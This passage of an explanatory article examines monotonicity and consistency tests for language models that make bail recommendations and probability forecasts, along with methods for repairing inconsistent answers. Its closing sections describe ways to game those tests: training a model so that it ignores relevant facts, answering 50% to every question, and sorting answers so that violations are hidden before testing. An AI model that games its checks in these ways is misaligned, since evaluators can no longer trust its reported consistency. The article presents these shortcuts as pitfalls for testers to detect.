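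By this standard, only 1–2% of the scores out of ten were consistent. Van Woerkom and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that ProPublica's data lack some of the facts that COMPAS used, so they do not conclude that COMPAS is erratic. For example, a score of 4 for the 25-year-old woman would look like a violation, but it would not be one if the 30-year-old had a much more serious drug problem that COMPAS counted and the data don't show. A tester who relies on dominance therefore needs every fact that could have affected the decision.

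The results were very different when the researchers had the main inputs. COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores. These recommendations were 100% consistent with the scores out of ten, but only 84% consistent with the "raw" scores that the program uses to calculate the scores out of ten.

That difference revealed a fault in the data. The conversion sorts people into ten bands by raw score, so a person with a higher raw score should never be in a lower band. Any conflict among the raw scores should therefore remain after conversion. Yet one man with a raw score of 0.14 was in band 7, while another with 0.11 was in band 8. Van Woerkom and colleagues could not determine the cause, which might be a data-entry error or a change of scale over time. As far as they know, nobody had noticed the problem before, although researchers had studied the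 data since 2016.

The fault does not affect the bail test, which used defendants' records, not their COMPAS scores. It may have affected Christakis and colleagues' models, whose low, medium and high ratings match COMPAS's own three categories. This suggests the models may have learned from COMPAS ratings. If so, they could have copied some of their violations from the data.

### Recorded reoffending

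In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), the same four researchers asked whether people's actual behaviour followed the order. They compared 5,873 people in the COMPAS data by age, sex, type of charge, prior offences and time in custody. Only 473 (8%) had an outcome that did not conflict with anyone else's.

Three-quarters of the inconsistent cases conflict with the outcome of one of two unusual people. A 23-year-old man with a felony charge and 11 prior offences did not reoffend, which conflicts with the outcomes of 1,765 people who looked like lower risks but did. A 49-year-old woman with a misdemeanour charge and no prior offences reoffended, which conflicts with the outcomes of 2,296 people who looked like higher risks but did not.

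Outcomes will sometimes break the order of predicted risk even if every prediction is correct, because some low-risk people reoffend and some high-risk people do not.

This 8% is also not comparable with the 95% of defendants whom GPT-3.5-turbo judged consistently. The bail test compared each defendant with ten altered copies, while here a person counts as inconsistent after a single conflict with any of thousands of other people. The low end of the estimate for all violations in the bail test at temperature 0 is 0.5% per comparison. If each comparison independently had that chance of a violation, about 95% of defendants would be consistent after ten comparisons and fewer than 1% after 1,000.

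### Human judges

Judges differ a great deal in how they treat similar defendants. When a risk tool recommends release, about 15% of judges follow the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% follow it more than 70% of the time, according to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*. When judges depart from the tool, they often do so because they give more weight than it does to a defendant's criminal history and the grade of the charge. So, at least on average, they seem to respond to these facts in the direction that a monotonicity check requires.

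A judge's previous career also makes a difference. In a study of nearly 70,000 New York City cases, described in the magazine Inquest by one of the researchers, former prosecutors and police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention than judges who had worked in neither law enforcement nor legal services. They also set cash bail about 32% higher on average. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the severity of the charge and the defendant's criminal history.

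Differences between judges can produce reversals even if every judge is consistent. Suppose half the judges in a city release anyone with up to three convictions, and the other half release nobody with a conviction. A man with one conviction and a man with two face the same charge, and each goes before a randomly chosen judge. A quarter of the time, the man with one conviction gets a strict judge and stays in jail while the man with two gets a lenient judge and is released.

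These studies therefore don't show how often an individual judge breaks the order. Court records rarely contain two defendants who went before the same judge and differed only in the length of their criminal record. An experiment could give each judge both versions of an invented case, several weeks apart and mixed in with other cases so that the second is harder to recognise. That would be a fairer comparison with a language model that sees each version in a separate session.

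## Correcting inconsistent answers, and whether consistency means accuracy

A tester can correct forecasts that are in the wrong order without asking the model again. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.10 by the end of 2027, 0.25 by 2028, 0.20 by 2029 and 0.40 by 2030. Isotonic regression replaces the two out-of-order values, 0.25 and 0.20, with their average, so the series becomes 0.10, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.40.

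If the average conflicts with another neighbour, the method averages that one in too, and continues until no value is lower than the one before it. For example, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10 first become 0.30, 0.225 and 0.225, which is still out of order, and then 0.25 for all three. The result is always the ordered series with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original.

### Why averaging cannot worsen the total score

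The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

Nested events have ordered outcomes as well as ordered probabilities. An event that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2029, so the four questions can resolve in only five ways: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 or 1111. Let a be the forecast for the narrower question and b the forecast for the wider one, with a above b, and let y and z be their outcomes. Averaging replaces both forecasts with m = (a + b)/2. Multiplying out the squares gives the amount by which the total score falls:

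[(a − y)² + (b − z)²] − [(m − y)² + (m − z)²] = (a − b)²/2 + (a − b)(z − y)

The first term on the right is positive because a and b differ. The second cannot be negative, because a is greater than b and z is at least as large as y. The total score therefore improves whatever the outcome.

Suppose the event first happens in 2029, so that the outcomes are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The original forecasts score 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.0725, and the repaired ones score 0.01 + 0.050625 + 0.600625 + 0.36 = 1.02125. The improvement is 0.05125, which matches the formula. For each of the other four possible outcomes, the improvement is 0.00125.

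The result also holds when the method averages three or more forecasts. Each series can be treated as a point in space, so that the total Brier score is the squared distance between the forecasts and the outcomes. Any mixture of two ordered series is also ordered, so the straight line from the repaired forecasts to the outcomes passes only through ordered series. If the first step along that line led closer to the original forecasts, the repaired series would not have been the closest ordered one. The angle at the repaired point, between the lines to the original forecasts and to the outcomes, is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the original forecasts are farther from the outcomes than the repaired ones are.

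The guarantee applies to the total score, not to each forecast. If the event never happens, the repair worsens the 2029 forecast, raising its score from 0.04 to about 0.051, but improves the 2028 forecast by slightly more.

The events must also be nested. If the questions had asked whether the event would happen in each year, rather than by the end of it, the event could happen in 2028 and not in 2029. Averaging would then add 0.04875 to the total score, so correcting the answers to a badly worded series can make good forecasts worse.

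#### Averaging or sorting

The repaired series implies no chance that the event first happens in 2029, which few forecasters would believe. Sorting the original numbers into 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40 avoids this. *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2008) proves that sorting never moves an estimate further overall from a quantity that is known to rise, and notes that the same is true of isotonic regression. Which method is better depends on how steeply the true quantity rises.

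In the example, sorting improves the total score by 0.10 if the event first happens in 2029 and does not change it otherwise. Sorting has a larger expected gain than averaging if the chance that the event first happens in 2029 is above 2.5%.

### Asking for one distribution

A tester can also prevent reversals by asking one question instead of four. The model divides 100% among the periods in which the event might first happen, say 10% by the end of 2027, 12% in 2028, 3% in 2029, 15% in 2030, and 60% later or never. The running totals give 10%, 22%, 25% and 40% for the four deadlines. These totals cannot fall, because no period can have a negative probability.

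This suits someone who needs usable forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the model would have kept the order unaided. It also doesn't prevent conflicts between sessions, since another user who asks only about 2028 might get 30%. To look for such conflicts, the tester can ask for the distribution twice, once in single years and once in two-year periods, and compare the totals at the deadlines they share.

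### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

Averaging and sorting treat every forecast as equally trustworthy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tests whether a language model can correct forecasts better by reading the reasoning behind them. The forecaster was GPT-5.1 with web search, and the questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote questions related to each original question, including chains of nested events, and the forecaster answered all of them. The table shows how four of the methods changed the results.

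| Method | Brier score | Size of monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −53% |
| Use a language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a language model to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |

The two methods that removed every violation were the least accurate of the four. Averaging ten runs halved the violations without using any rule about order, so random variation probably caused many of them.

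The trained model was a small Qwen model. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and penalized large departures from the original forecasts. When the researchers withheld the forecaster's reasoning, the improvement in its Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for the nearest consistent forecasts. The reasoning may help because it shows which of two conflicting answers deserves more trust, for example when one session found an important news report that the other missed.

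The paper warns that moving to the nearest consistent forecasts can reduce accuracy. This is compatible with the proof because a repair can improve the total score for a group of questions while making the forecast for the original question worse. The researchers calculated the Brier score from the original questions alone because they did not directly observe outcomes for the related ones.

#### FutureSearch's review

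FutureSearch uses a reviewing model that goes through an agent's forecasts in date order and can change pairs even if they break no logical rule. For example, forecasts of 8% that Russia invades another European country and 7% that it invades Austria break no rule, so isotonic regression would leave them unchanged. FutureSearch suggests raising the first a little and lowering the second a lot.

The review improved the average Brier score of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, but only four of the gains were statistically significant. According to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, most questions in the benchmark had no related questions, so the review did not change their forecasts. On the questions where it did make changes, the average gain was about 0.0048. The review costs a few dollars per benchmark run, compared with a few thousand for the agents'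 research.

The review also introduced errors. In eight cases, the reviewing model reached one number in its reasoning but recorded another, usually just the first digit, and FutureSearch corrected these before scoring. FutureSearch was also testing its own product. Since the reviewing model also judges which answers are plausible, part of the gain may come from that second judgment rather than from consistency.

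### Training a judge to agree with itself

Training can make a model more consistent, but that doesn't show that the model is right more often. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) drew 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's guidelines for its own models, then asked six models whether an AI's responses broke any of them. A response that breaks one rule also breaks the set, so the verdict on the set should never be more lenient than the verdict on any single rule in it.

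The models often broke this order. In one scenario, an AI said that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all the rules.

Liao and colleagues then trained another of the models, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdicts on the whole set match its verdicts on single rules. On scenarios held back from training, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They note that training the single-rule verdicts to match the whole-set verdicts would have been equally valid. There is no agreed list of correct verdicts, so if the model is too strict when it sees one rule at a time, the training has pushed its whole-set verdicts toward the same error.

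The relation may also have exceptions, because lawyers read a statute as a whole and one provision can properly narrow another. Liao and colleagues argue that the people who write the rules should state such interactions explicitly instead of leaving them to the model.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to test whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate. The system takes a question, generates related ones, and asks the forecaster for a probability for each. It finds the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to earn the guaranteed profit in the arbitrage metric, and returns the probability for the original question. The system can repeat this process, starting each round from the previous round's adjusted forecasts.

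They tried it with GPT-4o-mini on three checks:

- **Negation:** an event and its opposite should add up to 100%.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of a question should get the same probability.
- **Expected evidence:** the forecast for an event should equal the weighted average of the forecasts with and without some other event.

They did not try it on the consequence check, but they measured how the other repairs affected that check. The table gives failure rates and Brier scores for the news questions after four rounds.

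| Repair applied | Negation failures | Paraphrase failures | Conditional-probability failures | Consequence failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 88% | 10% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 96% | 3% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 95% | 2% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 98% | 0% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 87% | 6% | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced failures on the check it targeted, and failures on the expected-evidence check fell from 27% to 20%. The effects on other checks were mixed. Repairing negation raised failures on a check of "A and B" questions from 20% to 65%. All four repairs reduced failures on the consequence check, but two made the forecasts more accurate and two made them less accurate. A better result on that check therefore did not show whether this model's forecasts had become more accurate.

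#### Why this does not contradict the proof

The proof concerns nested events, which ArbitrageForecaster did not use for its repairs. It also covers the total score for all the questions in a group, while ArbitrageForecaster returns an answer to only one of them and is scored on that answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. The first answer implies odds of 4 to 1 for the event, and the second implies even odds. ArbitrageForecaster changes the odds to 2 to 1, which gives the event 67% and its opposite 33%. If the event happens, the original forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.25, a total of 0.29. The repaired forecasts score 0.11 each, a total of 0.22. The total improves, but the score for the event itself worsens from 0.04 to 0.11, and only that score counts towards ArbitrageForecaster's accuracy.

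The arbitrage calculation guarantees an improvement in the total logarithmic score, another standard measure of accuracy. The trader's profit equals this improvement and is positive for every possible outcome. But this guarantee also covers only the total. If a forecaster handles negated questions worse than the originals, mixing the two sets of answers can make the answers to the originals less accurate, which may be why accuracy fell when negation was repaired. Mixing in answers to a paraphrase is more like asking the same question twice, so it may help by reducing noise.

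The system's answers can remain inconsistent even on the check used to correct them, because it adjusts each answer by comparing it with the answer to a different question. Suppose three successive paraphrases of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%. The first moves to about 55% after comparison with the second, but the second moves to about 65% after comparison with the third, so the two answers still differ by about 10 percentage points.

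### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues also compared forecasters to see whether the less consistent ones had worse Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and Brier scores rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The table uses the arbitrage metric, except in the last row.

| Measure compared with the Brier score | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
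|---|---|---|
| Consequence check | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional-probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The frequentist metric gives similar correlations for the consequence check, 0.52 and 0.30. The conditional-probability check is a much better guide to accuracy. It requires the probability of A and B together to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Unlike the consequence check, it catches errors in both directions.

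The last row shows that scores on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, predicted accuracy slightly better than the consequence check did on both sets of forecasting questions. More capable models may do better at everything, so general ability could explain both their consistency and their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the correlation.

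The sample is also small, with only 15 forecasters, and it leaves out any that did worse than answering 50% every time. In a sample of this size, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.8, and a correlation of 0.92 with a true value from about 0.8 to 0.97. Even these ranges are too narrow, because many of the forecasters are the same model with a different prompt.

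FutureSearch found a stronger relationship among newer systems. Across its nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent and the most accurate, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 was last on both. Consistency also separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score separated 22.

General ability could explain this result too. The measure may also partly capture agreement with the reviewing model. If that model is a good forecaster, it will change accurate forecasts less than inaccurate ones, so accuracy will make an agent look consistent.

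#### When the two scores weigh mistakes differently

A large gain in consistency may hardly affect the Brier score if it comes from questions about unlikely events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives every question its correct base rate has an average score of about 0.149. Predicting all the rare events perfectly would improve this only to 0.125.

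A reversal between 5% and 1% fails the consequence check on the arbitrage metric, but averaging the two forecasts may improve their total Brier score by only 0.0008. This especially affects monotonicity checks, because early deadlines and narrow events often have low probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends also reporting the logarithmic score and calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of events.

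### Why averaging cannot repair a legal decision

Suppose a model refuses bail to a man with one conviction and grants it to an otherwise identical man with two. The tester can make the decisions consistent by granting bail to the first man or refusing it to the second, but can't average them, because each is a yes or a no. The check gives no reason to prefer either correction.

A program could correct inconsistent answers by changing as few decisions as possible, but the result would depend on which versions of the case the tester wrote, and that should not determine whether a real defendant goes free. For example, a model might refuse bail to a man with one conviction but grant it if he has two. If the model also grants bail with three convictions, the smallest change is to grant it with one. If the model instead refuses bail with no convictions, the smallest change is to refuse it with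 two.

A program can average inconsistent prison sentences, but it shouldn't. Suppose a model recommends 30 months for stealing $30,000 and 24 months for stealing $60,000. Averaging gives both men 27 months. If 24 months was right for the larger theft, that man serves three extra months because the model was too harsh on someone else. Forecasters can accept a worse answer to one question if their answers improve overall, but a court cannot make up for one person's unjust sentence by improving another's.

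#### What a reviewer should do with a reversed pair

The reviewer should first set aside both answers, since either could be wrong. The reviewer should then confirm that the expected order holds for this pair, and repeat both questions in case the reversal was random. Even if the new answers follow the expected order, the earlier reversal shows that the model's answer on this defendant is unstable, and asking again until the answers agree would hide this.

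A person then needs to decide the real case from the full file, preferably before seeing the model's recommendation. The altered copy exposed the problem, but it is not evidence about the defendant. A reviewer who remains unsure may be able to use the law, but not the check, to decide which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

The same fault may have affected other people. The reviewer can make the same change to the records of similar defendants and reopen earlier decisions if the reversal happens again.

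#### Models that cannot reverse the order

For legal data in a table, a developer can build a model that never treats a worse case more leniently. A simple example is a points system. A defendant might get no points for a clean record, two for one conviction and three for two or more, plus two for a felony charge. The model recommends release if the total is three or less. Making a fact worse never removes points, so a case that is worse in one or more facts and milder in none can't have a lower total.

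A computer can learn the number of points from past cases under the same restriction. Such a restriction need not reduce accuracy, since Wang and Gupta's bar-exam model followed one and predicted about as well as the neural network that violated it.

The guarantee covers only the facts in the table. If a language model fills in the table from a court file, it may miscount the convictions, and the worse record could still end up with fewer points. The developer must also choose the right direction for every fact. A model required to predict more reoffending for robbery than for theft would always follow that rule, but its predictions would conflict with the English reoffending figures.

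### Passing by ignoring relevant facts

A points system that gives no points for anything also keeps the order, and developers are more likely to end up with something similar if they use the violation rate as a target. Suppose a bail model responds to a worse record as follows, before and after training to reduce violations:

| Effect of a worse record | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
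| Stricter decision | 40 of 100 pairs | 2 of 100 pairs |
| Same decision | 55 of 100 pairs | 98 of 100 pairs |
| More lenient decision | 5 of 100 pairs | 0 of 100 pairs |

The violation rate falls from 5% to zero, but the record now has almost no effect on the model's answers. A tester who reports all three rows will notice this. Including some pairs of very different cases also helps, such as a first charge of shoplifting and a charge of armed robbery against a man who has repeatedly fled before trial. If a model treats those two cases alike, its answers need explaining even though they pass the check.

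A forecaster that answers 50% to every question also passes the consequence, negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, though its Brier score is always 0.25. It fails the conditional-probability check, which requires it to give two events a 25% chance of both happening (50% of 50%), because it answers 50% to that question too. Using several kinds of check therefore makes this strategy harder. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training, or having a second model look for new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail.

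Liao and colleagues tested their trained judge for a similar shortcut. It still gave all three possible verdicts (yes, no and unsure), and training had changed only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts, compared with 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set. A tester can make the same comparison for a bail model by recording its decisions on ordinary cases before and after training.

A developer can also hide monotonicity violations by sorting or averaging a model's answers before anyone tests them. The corrected forecasts may be worth using, but a tester needs the original answers to evaluate the model itself.
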